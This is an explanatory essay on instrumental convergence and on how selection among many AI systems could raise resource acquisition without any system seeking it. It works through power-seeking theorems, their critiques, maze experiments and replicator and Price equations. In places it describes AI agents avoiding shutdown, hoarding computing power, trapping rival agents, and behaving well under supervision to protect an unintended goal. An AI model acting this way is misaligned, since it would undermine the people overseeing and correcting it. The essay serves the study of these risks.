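# How selection among many AI systems could favour resource acquisition that no single system seeks

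## What would it mean for resource-seeking to appear in a population of AI systems?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same intermediate ones, such as gathering resources and staying in operation. Resources are whatever a system needs to run, act or multiply, including computing power, money, energy, data and access to other systems. Writers on AI risk usually defend instrumental convergence with a single-agent argument, in which one capable AI system works out that resources would serve its goal, whatever that goal is. The selection argument is that if some AI systems in a population survive and multiply more than others, and gathering resources helps them do so, then resource-gathering systems will become more common, whatever any of them intends.

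Suppose a thousand small firms each use an AI agent (a program that can take actions, such as sending invoices and moving money, as well as write text) to keep their books. The agents differ in small ways, mostly because different people wrote their instructions. Some chase payment on the day a bill falls due, keep a large cash balance in an account they manage, and rent extra computers to run more checks at the end of the month. Others do none of this. Every quarter, owners whose agents lost money replace them with copies of a more successful firm's agent. If holding cash and renting computers go along with profit, then after enough rounds the surviving agents will hold more money and use more computing power than the original thousand did, even though no owner asked for this and nobody built any of the agents to want either.

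### The argument from one agent's goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the single-agent argument its modern form. In *The Basic AI Drives*, published in conference proceedings in 2008, Omohundro (2007) described a set of "drives" in advanced AI, by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his conference presentation, is a robot whose only goal is to play chess and which chooses the actions most likely to serve that goal. It can't play if somebody turns it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It needs computing power to run its algorithms, so it has a reason to get more. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), an essay on Omohundro's website, adds that the robot has a reason to get money, which would pay for chess books and tutors, and to acquire resources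 early, because it can then use them for longer and keep them from rivals. The goal gives no weight to the people who lose out. The same reasoning applies to almost any other goal, since almost every goal takes space, time, energy and matter.

The name and the standard definition come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he calls an instrumental value convergent if attaining it would raise the chances of realising the agent's goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and he infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such values. This prediction depends on agents noticing what is useful, so Bostrom expects it to hold better the more intelligent the agent is. He thought "drive" a misleading word for this, because an agent can pursue something useful without having an urge to, as most people do when they file tax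 returns to avoid trouble.

On this view, even a modest goal can lead to open-ended acquisition. An agent that only has to make 32 paperclips could then use further resources to check the count again and again, as long as it gave up nothing to get them and had no better action available. But Bostrom allowed that agents may not find the effort worthwhile if they have no easy way to get resources, or if they compete with others of similar power. The second exception matters a lot here because each member of a population of AI systems faces others like it.

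*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) paraphrases instrumental convergence as the claim that an instrumentally rational agent with randomly generated final goals would be more likely than not to pursue a given thing, such as resources. Several "power-seeking theorems" prove results of this kind under fairly specific assumptions. The agent need not reason explicitly about the usefulness of resources, because training can also shape it to act on that usefulness. For example, a developer might reward an agent for finishing long projects and end up with one that takes spare computing time by habit. In either case, the agent seeks resources because doing so serves its own goal.

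### The argument from selection

Selection works without a goal. In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions, stated generally enough to apply outside biology. Individuals must differ (variation), different kinds must survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and parents and offspring must resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). While all three hold, the population changes. Among the bookkeeping agents, the differing instructions supply the variation, the owners' quarterly decisions supply the differential fitness, and copying supplies the heredity. Whether real AI systems meet these conditions, and how fully, is disputed.

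Fitness, in this sense, is the rate at which a type of system persists and multiplies relative to other types. It does not imply that the type is good. Suppose the acquisitive bookkeeping agents start as 1 in 100, and their numbers grow by 10 per cent each quarter relative to the rest. After 48 quarters, or twelve years, they make up about half the population. If the owners made the same comparison weekly, with the same effect each time, it would take 48 weeks. The habit must also be heritable, meaning that copies tend to share it with their originals. An agent that did well because its firm landed a big client would pass on nothing that helped the next firm.

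Lewontin pointed out that the conditions don't depend on a particular mechanism of inheritance, which can be cultural as well as genetic. Nor do they require scarcity. If two bacterial strains grow in more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster still comes to make up the larger share. His most telling example is a set of test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman's group, in which RNA molecules copied themselves with the help of an enzyme. In the presence of a chemical that interfered with copying, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0. At those rates, the ratio of mutant to original grows about 1,400-fold in 41 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

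RNA molecules have no goals, so this case shows that a population can come to look well equipped for its environment without any member having a purpose. The result also depends on the environment. Another mutant from the same experiments copied itself faster when its building blocks were scarce, which is closer to using resources sparingly than to seeking more of them. If computing bills ruined the small firms, the surviving bookkeeping agents would be the ones that used little computing. Lewontin's conditions are therefore not enough for the selection argument, which also needs the premise that gathering resources raises fitness in the environment where the systems actually compete.

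In the talk, Omohundro observed that evolution and markets put pressure only on weaknesses that competitors are exploiting now, whereas a self-improving AI could examine its own structure for weaknesses that nobody has yet found. An agent that reasons its way to stockpiling computing power can begin as soon as it is running, even if it has no rivals, while selection needs systems that already differ and repeated rounds of copying.

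### A short history

The argument from selection is much older than the argument from a single agent's reasoning. On 13 June 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler, writing as "Cellarius", published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a New Zealand newspaper. He proposed that "subservience to the use of man" had done among machines what natural selection does among animals and plants, and he expected machines to gain supremacy over people although they would feel neither ambition nor avarice. Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012 focused on the reasoning of a single agent, and attention largely stayed there until 2023, when the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would give AI systems drives for self-preservation, dominance and resource accumulation. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that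 people select AI much as breeders select dogs, and may well select for docility, although AI systems that "went feral" and reproduced without supervision could be a grave danger. In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned about "evolvable AI" in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They distinguished breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control copying, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment that nobody controls. Boudry replied in May, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), that the dangerous scenario is further off than they suggest, and later repeated the argument in a PNAS commentary. In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that even breeding can go wrong, because people can judge a complex system only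 by its outward behaviour and so may miss rare catastrophic failures.

### What the population consists of

Lewontin's conditions apply to anything that varies, multiplies and passes on its traits, from molecules to whole species. "A population of AI systems" is therefore an incomplete description until we specify what counts as a member, and there are at least five candidates.

| Member | How it multiplies | How it disappears |
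|---|---|---|
| Model (the numbers, or weights, that training produces) | The developer loads the same weights onto more machines, or trains a successor from them | The developer retires it, or operators stop running it |
| Product version (a model with its tools and settings) | The vendor builds the next release on it, or rivals imitate it | The vendor withdraws it, or customers leave |
| System prompt (an operator's standing instructions to a model) | People paste it into other deployments and edit it | Somebody overwrites it |
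| Running copy (one process with its own task and memory) | An operator, or a system with enough access, starts another | The task ends, or somebody stops the process |
| Firm together with its AI | The firm expands, or other firms adopt its methods | The firm goes bankrupt, or a rival absorbs it |

All thousand bookkeeping agents might run on the same model. The owners would then be copying system prompts, and the weights would stay the same through every round of selection. An inspector who examined only the model would find no change, even as the agents' combined balances grew. In a letter to PNAS, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want assessors to look beyond the model to the system around it and ask, "Can this system become a lineage?" They say that prompts, memories, adapters (small add-on sets of weights), tools, code and policies may persist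 from one version to the next, and that selection may come from benchmarks, user engagement and market performance.

Selection at different levels can also favour opposite outcomes. Lewontin describes a mutant of the fungus *Aspergillus* in which an abnormal particle crowds out the normal kind inside the cell, while cells left with only the abnormal particle die. Similarly, a system prompt that was good at winning budget from managers might spread between a firm's departments while the firm moved towards bankruptcy. The outcome would depend on whether competition among prompts spread it faster than competition among firms removed it.

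Software also makes individuals hard to count. Advanced software agents might swap memories, download skills and duplicate themselves, so that a population of them might resemble, in Bostrom's phrase, a "functional soup" more than a society of distinct persons. He concluded that such an agent need not care much whether a particular copy survives, provided its goals persist. By contrast, Self-Aware Systems argues that although losing one copy among many is less of a catastrophe, a copy would still usually protect itself, because it would be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

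Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same difficulty, quoting the engineer Eric Drexler. In Drexler's account, selection in AI development acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, and whole systems face no survival pressure; a single "system" may be dozens of models that start up for a brief task and then vanish. This is a strong reason not to treat the running copy as the organism, but a much weaker objection to treating product versions, system prompts or firms that way, since they last for months or years and their success or failure affects what people copy next.

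### Three claims about resources

Resource-seeking in a population of AI systems can mean that each system seeks resources (the individual claim), that the typical system gathers more than its predecessors did (the average claim), or that the population as a whole holds more of the world's resources than before (the total claim). None of these claims implies either of the others.

An agent seeks a resource, rather than just using it, when it chooses actions because it expects them to lead to that resource. One way to test for this is to cut off the supply. An agent that seeks computing power will look for another source, while an agent with a fixed habit of renting three servers will stop when those servers are unavailable.

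Suppose a world has 1,000 units of computing power and 100 agents with fixed habits. Ninety of them draw 1 unit each and ten draw 3, for a total of 120 units, or 12 per cent of the supply. The agents that draw 3 do slightly better work, so users copy them more. Some rounds later there are still 100 agents, but 40 draw 1 unit and 60 draw 3. The average has risen from 1.2 units to 2.2, and the total from 12 per cent of the supply to 22. No agent has changed its habits, and none would try to replace a lost server. The claims about the total and the average are therefore true, but the claim about individual agents is false.

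The total can grow without any shift towards acquisitive types. If users had found all the agents equally good and copied the original mixture until there were 500 of them, the average would have stayed at 1.2 units while the total reached 60 per cent. Growth in AI systems' share of the world's computing power is therefore weak evidence that selection is favouring more acquisitive systems, since it may only reflect wider use of AI. The average can also rise while the total falls. Fifty agents with 2.2 units each hold 110 units, fewer than the original hundred did. And a hundred agents that strongly seek resources may hold very little if their owners enforce a strict limit.

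An AI system "holds" a resource only to the extent that it decides what happens to the resource and the owner cannot, or in practice does not, take it back. For example, the cash in a bookkeeping agent's account belongs to the firm, and it counts towards the population's share only to that extent.

Some of the disagreement in the 2026 exchange looks different once the claims are separated. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, which announced the April paper from Szathmáry's institute, warns that AI systems and people draw on common resources, so an efficiently self-replicating system will sooner or later divert some that people need to survive. This is a version of the total claim, and it needs no premise about motives. Much of Boudry's argument is against the individual claim. He argues that today's systems want nothing beyond what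 people have programmed into them, and that a language model nobody prompts will sit idle for ever. Even if he is entirely right, this does not refute the total claim, as he in effect accepts when he remarks that a virus need not want to kill anyone to do great damage. His better objection to the total claim is that people still decide which systems multiply. Separating the claims also weakens a common inference on the other side. A laboratory test in which one model hoards computing time supports the individual claim for that model, but if its developers respond by deleting it and copying a more restrained one, average resource-seeking in the population goes down.

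## What do the power-seeking theorems prove about a single agent?

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that almost any goal gives an agent reason to gather resources. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), the best-known of several attempts to turn the argument into mathematics, proves that in many simple environments, most goals an agent might have make it best to keep options open and avoid shutdown. The theorems concern the options of ideal agents, so they don't directly show that trained agents would gather resources. Much of the later debate is over whether anyone can extend the results to resources and to trained agents.

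### States, rewards and policies

The theorems use Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. Each process has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, and a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A reward function gives every state a number and represents the agent's goal. A policy picks an action in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

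Later rewards usually count for less. The agent multiplies a reward that is t steps away by γ (gamma) to the power t, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step from now on is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If γ is 0.1, the same rewards are worth about 1.11. An agent with γ close to 1 is therefore far-sighted.

Turner and colleagues' main example is small enough to work by hand. An agent stands at a fork with three exits and can't return after choosing one. One exit leads to a state called Off here, where the agent stays for ever. Another leads to a left-hand room with two spots, L1 and L2. The agent can stay at L1 indefinitely, but from L2 it must return to L1 on the next step. The last exit leads to a right-hand room with spots R1 and R2, where the agent can stay at either spot or move between them. Turner and colleagues leave the reward function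 unspecified so that they can vary it and see what the optimal policies have in common.

### POWER as average success across goals

They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and write POWER in capitals for the technical quantity. To find the POWER of a state, draw a reward function at random, work out the most reward an optimal agent could collect from that state, and average over all the draws. With two adjustments, this gives

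POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where V*(s, γ) is the greatest discounted reward available from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start. The subtraction removes a reward that the agent has no control over. The factor in front converts a total into an average per step, since the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1.

Suppose the reward of each state is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent at Off receives the same reward r at every step, worth r/(1 − γ) in total. Subtracting the initial r leaves rγ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives r. Since r averages 1/2, Off has a POWER of 1/2.

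An agent at R1 can stay there or move to R2 and stay there, so from the next step on it receives the larger of two random numbers. The larger number is below x only if both are, which has probability x². Its probability density is therefore 2x, and its average is the integral of 2x² from 0 to 1, or 2/3. This average is the POWER of R1, whatever the discount rate. In general, an agent that can reach any of n such states in one step and stay there has a POWER of n/(n + 1), which is 3/4 for three states and 10/11 for ten. Each additional state raises POWER, but by less than the one before.

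L1's POWER falls in between. If L2 has the higher reward, the agent can visit it only on every other step. The agent's reward averages 2/3 on odd-numbered steps and 1/2 on even-numbered steps, so L1's POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). This is close to 2/3 for a very short-sighted agent and falls towards 7/12 as the agent becomes more far-sighted.

These numbers depend on the assumed spread of goals. If every possible goal rewarded only Off, Off would have the most POWER. They also depend on the agent knowing its environment perfectly. Turner and colleagues describe a world with an astronomical number of actions, where going left leads to a choice of two end points and going right leads to a choice of three. Two of the three on the right can each be reached only by one particular action. An ideal agent has more power on the right. An agent that learns by trial and error would almost certainly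 never find those two actions, so in practice it has more power on the left, where it can find two end points instead of one. Similarly, processors give no power to a system that cannot work out how to use them.

### What "most goals" means

The main theorems are based on counting reward functions and don't require rewards to be evenly spread. An orbit is the set of reward functions produced by rearranging one reward function's values among the states in every possible way. By Turner and colleagues' definition, an action tends to be optimal when, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour it over the alternative as favour the alternative over it.

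The proof pairs each reward function that favours the left-hand room with one that favours the right-hand room. The right-hand room contains a copy of every option in the left-hand room, with R1 in place of L1 and R2 in place of L2. So if a reward function makes the left-hand room better, swapping the rewards of the matching spots makes the right-hand room better. Two different reward functions never get the same partner, because repeating the swap recovers the original. The reward functions that favour left therefore can't outnumber those that favour right.

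In some orbits, strictly fewer reward functions favour going left than going right. Suppose R2 is worth 1, L1 is worth 0.8 and everything else is worth 0. A far-sighted agent goes right and gets 1 per step. Swapping the values of L1 with R1 and L2 with R2 makes L2 worth 1 and R1 worth 0.8. Going right is still better, because the agent can get 0.8 per step there, whereas in the left-hand room it has to alternate between 1 and 0, for an average of 0.5.

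Optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown for a similar reason. Turner and colleagues proved that, for agents that maximise average reward over the long run, optimal policies tend not to end up in any given resting place when others are available. Shutdown is a single resting place, and an agent that enters it can never reach another. In Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while turning away leaves thousands of long-run patterns of play within reach. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to turn away, although very few of them resemble the game's actual score.

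It isn't true by definition that optimal agents seek POWER. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in which one route leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the second route is optimal with probability 2/3. The more powerful state gives access to three states where the agent can stay, and the less powerful state gives access to two of those three. If the best of the three is one of those two, the agent reaches it sooner through the less powerful state.

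Turner and colleagues acknowledge several limits to these results. The theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, but learned policies are rarely optimal, and in most real tasks the agent can't observe everything. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. The count also gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, although developers try to specify good reward functions rather than assign rewards at random.

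### From perfect agents to trained ones

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the agent doesn't have to be optimal, and replaces optimality with a condition called retargetability. Suppose Pac-Man will end up with one of three outcomes: death, a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to them. Death gets the 10 in two of these settings, so an agent that picks the most valuable outcome survives in the other four. The proof relies on the fact that each setting that leads to death has two distinct rearrangements that lead to survival. More generally, if each setting that leads to outcome A has n rearrangements that lead to outcomes in a set B, and no two settings share any of these rearrangements, then settings that lead to B outnumber settings that lead to A by at least n to 1.

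Many decision rules meet this condition, including some crude ones. A rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only on a 1 is retargetable, and so is picking an outcome at random. A rule that chooses death whatever its settings is not retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli argue that developers want systems they can direct to many tasks, which pushes them towards retargetable training methods. Their theorem covers goal-directed agents but is not specific to them. An agent that picks at random among the three outcomes survives two times in three, so it "tends to seek power" in their sense, even though it isn't choosing survival because of what survival leads to.

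A further difficulty is that training has already ruled out most goals a trained agent could have. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore count only goals that fit everything the agent did in training. In the game CoinRun, for example, training levels always have the coin at the far end, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end of the level.

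Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or carry on. The rewards of the new states played no part in training, so swapping them produces another goal that fits the training just as well. Suppose shutdown is the best choice under one goal, and the agent could instead reach any of nine other states and keep returning to it. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward of any one of the nine makes carrying on better, because the agent can then collect the larger reward repeatedly instead of once. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has nine counterparts that favour carrying on. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90 per cent when n is nine.

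Krakovna and Kramar's result rests on many assumptions, which they state openly. The agent must learn a goal, and training must pick that goal at random from those that fit its training. States and actions must be finite, rewards must never be negative, and the agent must be far-sighted. No situation from training may be reachable from the new one. This last condition is severe, since an office assistant that gets one strange request will usually be back to familiar ones within the hour. The assumption of random choice matters even more, because the figure of 90 per cent comes directly from it.

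In an earlier paper, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares set out to formalize Omohundro's argument with a model that represents resources directly. Their model divides the universe into regions, and an agent decides how to distribute resources among them, which affects both how the regions change and what resources it has available later. According to *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares worked, the model predicts that agents will trade and cooperate only while that gains them more than taking resources by force or other means. It also predicts that a powerful agent will have an incentive to reshape the regions where people live, unless its goal gives value to the state of those regions. The prediction about trade depends on how strong the other parties are, since an agent may have to use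 up many of its own resources to take them from an equal.

### Does being useful mean being pursued?

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of this supports the conclusion people usually draw from it. He finds two claims in Bostrom's definition and adds a third that the argument for catastrophe needs:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals.
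- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people pursue money to some extent, and very few pursue world domination. Each claim therefore needs an argument of its own. (Another philosopher, Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, thinks that even the starting point is incomplete without an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.)

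The distinction between Goal Pursuit and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is sound, but it weakens the argument for catastrophe more than the argument for resource-seeking. Thorstad does pursue a salary, which is a form of resource-seeking. An AI agent that rented every spare processor it could, but never stole one, would fit Goal Pursuit and fall far short of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

Thorstad also doubts that developers will deploy agents whose goals are sufficiently wrong. He says language models understand a good deal about morality and don't take instructions as dangerously literally as the systems in older examples. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. This is good evidence that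 the model understood the problem, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do in the middle of a long task. Thorstad also observes that a system that wanted to disempower people would have no reason to announce it.

Thorstad's first objection is that Turner and colleagues prove the wrong thing. A result about avoiding shutdown helps to answer the objection that people could switch a dangerous system off, but it gives no reason to expect the system to be dangerous. POWER is the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, and an agent might want more of it in order to save the whales. Thorstad is right that the proof leaves this gap, which Turner and colleagues fill with a conjecture.

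He then proposes replacing the single Off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep in various ways, which the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 97 of these states, there are three resting places elsewhere, and all the rewards are independent draws, there is a 97 per cent chance that the best state is in Dreamland. By Turner and colleagues' reasoning, most agents would go there. If that is right, adding Dreamland is an easy way to make agents harmless. One could reply that a clever agent would see the 97 states as much the same, but that means giving up counting states, which was the basis of the theorem.

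Dreamland shows that the fractions depend on how the modeller divides up the world, but it is less clear that this undermines the theorems' result entirely. If 97 ways of counting sheep amount to one outcome, then so does shutdown, while the world outside still offers many outcomes that differ in ways a goal could depend on. Shutdown would still account for fewer outcomes, though nobody knows how to calculate the margin.

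Thorstad's last objection is more fundamental. An agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. An agent that values Off at 3, each spot in the left-hand room at 2, each spot in the right-hand room at 1, and the fork and the two entrances at 0 shuts itself down. If it cares only about the long run, Off is the single best choice in about 19 per cent of the rearrangements of those eight numbers. That percentage would matter if training could easily have produced an agent with one of the other arrangements, but Thorstad sees no reason to assume so. He would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her, and the many other crimes he could commit don't make it a matter of luck that he helps.

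### Replies, and what is left

Krakovna and Kramar's theorem partly answers the last objection. It counts only the rearrangements that are indistinguishable from the actual goal in training, and these are a much better guide to what training could easily have produced. Thorstad can still deny that training picks among them at random. A person brought up to help old ladies across the road will probably help old men too, although the upbringing is logically compatible with robbing old men. How AI systems generalise from training to new situations is an empirical question that a theorem can't settle.

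Training might even favour goals that motivate power-seeking. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an AI system that has a broad goal its developers didn't intend and expects supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. The system therefore behaves well and earns high reward, which strengthens the unintended goal. If this happens, such goals would be more common among trained systems than if goals were drawn at random. But the process requires a system that already has such a goal and understands that people are supervising it, so it doesn't explain where the goal comes from.

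In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to study rational agents with randomly selected desires. He finds that such agents are biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving their present desires. He also finds some bias towards keeping options open, but Thorstad reports that Gallow doubts disempowering people would keep an agent's options open, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with. In a reply to commenters, Gallow explained that two of these biases conflict. An early action that opens up more choices is part of more plans, which counts in its favour, but those plans are less predictable, which counts against it. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a given case.

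Tarsney, answering Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, tries to preserve as much of the result as he can with fewer assumptions. His agent moves through a decision tree, and at each point it has a set of lotteries, which are the probability distributions over final outcomes that it could bring about. Its goals are random, in that no outcome is favoured in advance and only complete indifference is ruled out. If one branch offers every lottery that another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, as might happen with extra money or computing power, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will accept some loss or risk to reach it.

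Gallow had warned that a convenient definition of power can make it trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney grants that his proofs are elementary, but they yield a real prediction, that an agent will be willing to give something up for power. The weakness is that real actions rarely just add possibilities, since most open some and close others.

He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what agents with random goals will choose, because which situation confers more power can depend on what the agent wants. With ten possible outcomes, for example, one situation might let the agent veto any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another might let it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest, giving that outcome a probability of 1/4. An agent that likes nine outcomes and hates one should choose the veto,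 which guarantees an outcome it likes, while the boost gives it only an 11/12 chance of one. An agent that likes only one outcome should choose the boost, which gives it a 1/4 chance of that outcome, while the veto gives it 1/9.

The exception is an agent close to absolute power, one that could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Agents with nearly any goal would find that power attractive, and the ranking problem mostly disappears. Tarsney contrasts this with a world of many powerful parties, where nobody can hope for absolute power and pursuing power is risky and closes off other good options. He concludes that instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what agents will do in such a world. Bostrom likewise made an exception for agents with rivals of similar power.

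### Two agents in one maze

The theorems so far place one agent in an environment without goals of its own. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) reports computer experiments that measured POWER when two agents share a world. One simulated agent stands for a human and the other for a powerful AI. The "human" agent learns first, while the "AI" agent moves at random. The experimenters then freeze what the "human" agent has learned and train the "AI" agent against it, to represent an AI that learns far faster than people do. They repeat this for many pairs of statistically independent reward functions, so one agent's goal gives no information about the other's.

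The larger experiments used a maze of 31 cells, which gives 961 possible pairs of positions. The human agent had the most POWER when it stood at a junction and the AI agent was in a dead end. Positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other, even though their goals were unrelated. This pattern appeared often enough across the series for Harris to call it direct experimental evidence for instrumental convergence.

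The experimenters then stopped the agents from occupying the same cell. This reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents' interests, because both agents lost POWER when they were next to each other. It increased the conflict between far-sighted agents. The AI agent had the most POWER when it could trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor. The experimenters were surprised that this advantage appeared quite abruptly as they made the agents more far-sighted.

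Harris describes the findings as existence proofs from selected examples, not a systematic study. The set-up also favours conflict, because the human agent can never adapt to the AI agent, bargain with it or retaliate. Agents become rivals when they want different things and won't give way, but they can also have power without competing for it. In Tarsney's example, some friends are ordering a pizza, and all of them are so deferential that they would accept any topping another suggested. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza.

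Agents can also behave differently in a group even when nobody gives them opposing goals. In *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single AI agents and to teams of them, working as a consultancy or a software company. Teams of aligned models produced solutions that served the business goals better than those of single agents but were less aligned.

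Neither experiment involves selection, even though several agents were pursuing goals side by side. In the maze, an agent trapped in the corridor does not disappear, and one that traps its rival leaves no copies. The next pair of reward functions comes from the same distribution however well the last pair did. So although the agents vary, Lewontin's conditions of differential fitness and heredity both fail. To study selection in the maze, an experimenter would have to copy the agents that collected the most reward, discard the others and run the maze again.

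## How can selection increase resource acquisition when no system seeks it?

If people copy some agents more often than others, those agents will make up a growing share of the population. Suppose 1,000 AI agents translate documents for a fee. Ten have a standing instruction to reinvest their earnings in the business, which pays for more computing power and occasionally another copy. The other 990 pay their earnings to their owners and multiply only as new customers sign up. The number of reinvesting agents grows by 10 per cent a period, and the number of ordinary agents by 5 per cent. After one period there are 11 reinvesting agents and, on average, 1,039.5 ordinary ones, so the reinvesting agents' share has risen from 1 per cent to 1.047 per cent.

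If the number of reinvesting agents grows by 10% each period and the number of ordinary agents by 5%, the ratio of reinvesting to ordinary agents grows by a factor of 1.10/1.05, or about 1.048, every period. Starting at 1 to 99, the ratio reaches 1 to 1 after about 99 periods and 99 to 1 after about 198. No agent changes its behaviour, and none seeks resources, since the reinvesting agents only follow a fixed instruction.

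### The replicator equation

Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, derives the general rule, known as the replicator equation, in a few lines. Let Pᵢ be the number of systems of type i. Let fᵢ, the type's fitness, be the rate at which that number grows, so that Pᵢ changes at the rate fᵢPᵢ. The type's share of the population, pᵢ, is Pᵢ divided by the total number of systems. The total grows at the average of all the types' fitnesses, weighted by their shares, and f̄ stands for this average. A type's share grows at the type's own rate minus the rate of the total, which gives

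dpᵢ/dt = (fᵢ − f̄) pᵢ

where dpᵢ/dt is the speed at which the share changes over time, t. A type gains share while it grows faster than average and loses share while it grows more slowly. A boom that raises every type's growth rate by the same amount has no effect on the shares.

With only two types, the right-hand side becomes the difference between their growth rates times p(1 − p), where p is the faster type's share. For the translation agents, growth of 10 and 5 per cent a period corresponds to continuous rates of 0.0953 and 0.0488. The reinvesting agents' share rises by 0.046 percentage points a period when it is 1 per cent and by 1.16 points when it is 50 per cent, about 25 times as much, although their growth advantage is the same. Their share takes about 52 periods to rise from 1 to 10 per cent, and only 47 more to reach 50 per cent.

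If each period is a quarter, 99 periods are almost 25 years, and two growth rates are unlikely to stay constant for that long.

### The Price equation

The replicator equation follows types, while the Price equation follows the average of a trait. It bears the name of George Price, a chemist and science journalist who turned to evolutionary theory. In the notation of Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, slightly simplified, it is

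Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the numerical value of a parent's trait, z̄ is its average over the population, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation to the next. Relative fitness, w, is the share of the next generation that descends from a parent, divided by the parent's share of the present one, so its average is always 1. Cov(w, z), the covariance of fitness and the trait, is the average of w times z minus the product of their averages. It is positive when parents with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. Δz is the difference between a parent's trait and the average among its offspring, and E is the average over all parents. Gardner calls the covariance the selection term and the rest the transmission term.

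Let z be the computing power an agent draws, with 3 units for a reinvesting agent and 1 for an ordinary one. The average starts at 1.02 units. The whole population grows by 5.05 per cent in the first period, so w, each type's growth relative to the population's, is 1.10/1.0505 = 1.0471 for reinvesting agents and 1.05/1.0505 = 0.9995 for ordinary ones. The covariance of w and z is 0.00094. If copying is exact, Δz is zero and the average rises by that amount, to 1.02094. By the time the two types are equally common, the average is rising by about 0.023 units a period.

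Price also showed that the covariance equals the variance of the trait times the slope of the best-fit line relating fitness to the trait. The slope stays at about 0.02 throughout, but the start is slow because the variance is only 0.04 when almost all the agents are alike, compared with 1 when they are evenly split.

The transmission term can cancel the gain from selection. If owners lower the settings slightly, so that reinvesting agents draw 2.9 units in the next period instead of 3, the term is −0.00105. This outweighs the gain of 0.00094 from selection, so the average falls. When the growth advantage is modest, a 3 per cent loss of the trait in each round of copying is enough to reverse the trend.

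Neither equation has a term for what a system wants, expects or works out. A population of planners and a population of thermostats would have the same shares if they had the same growth rates. Scientists have therefore been able to use the Price equation in fields as far from biology as cosmology.

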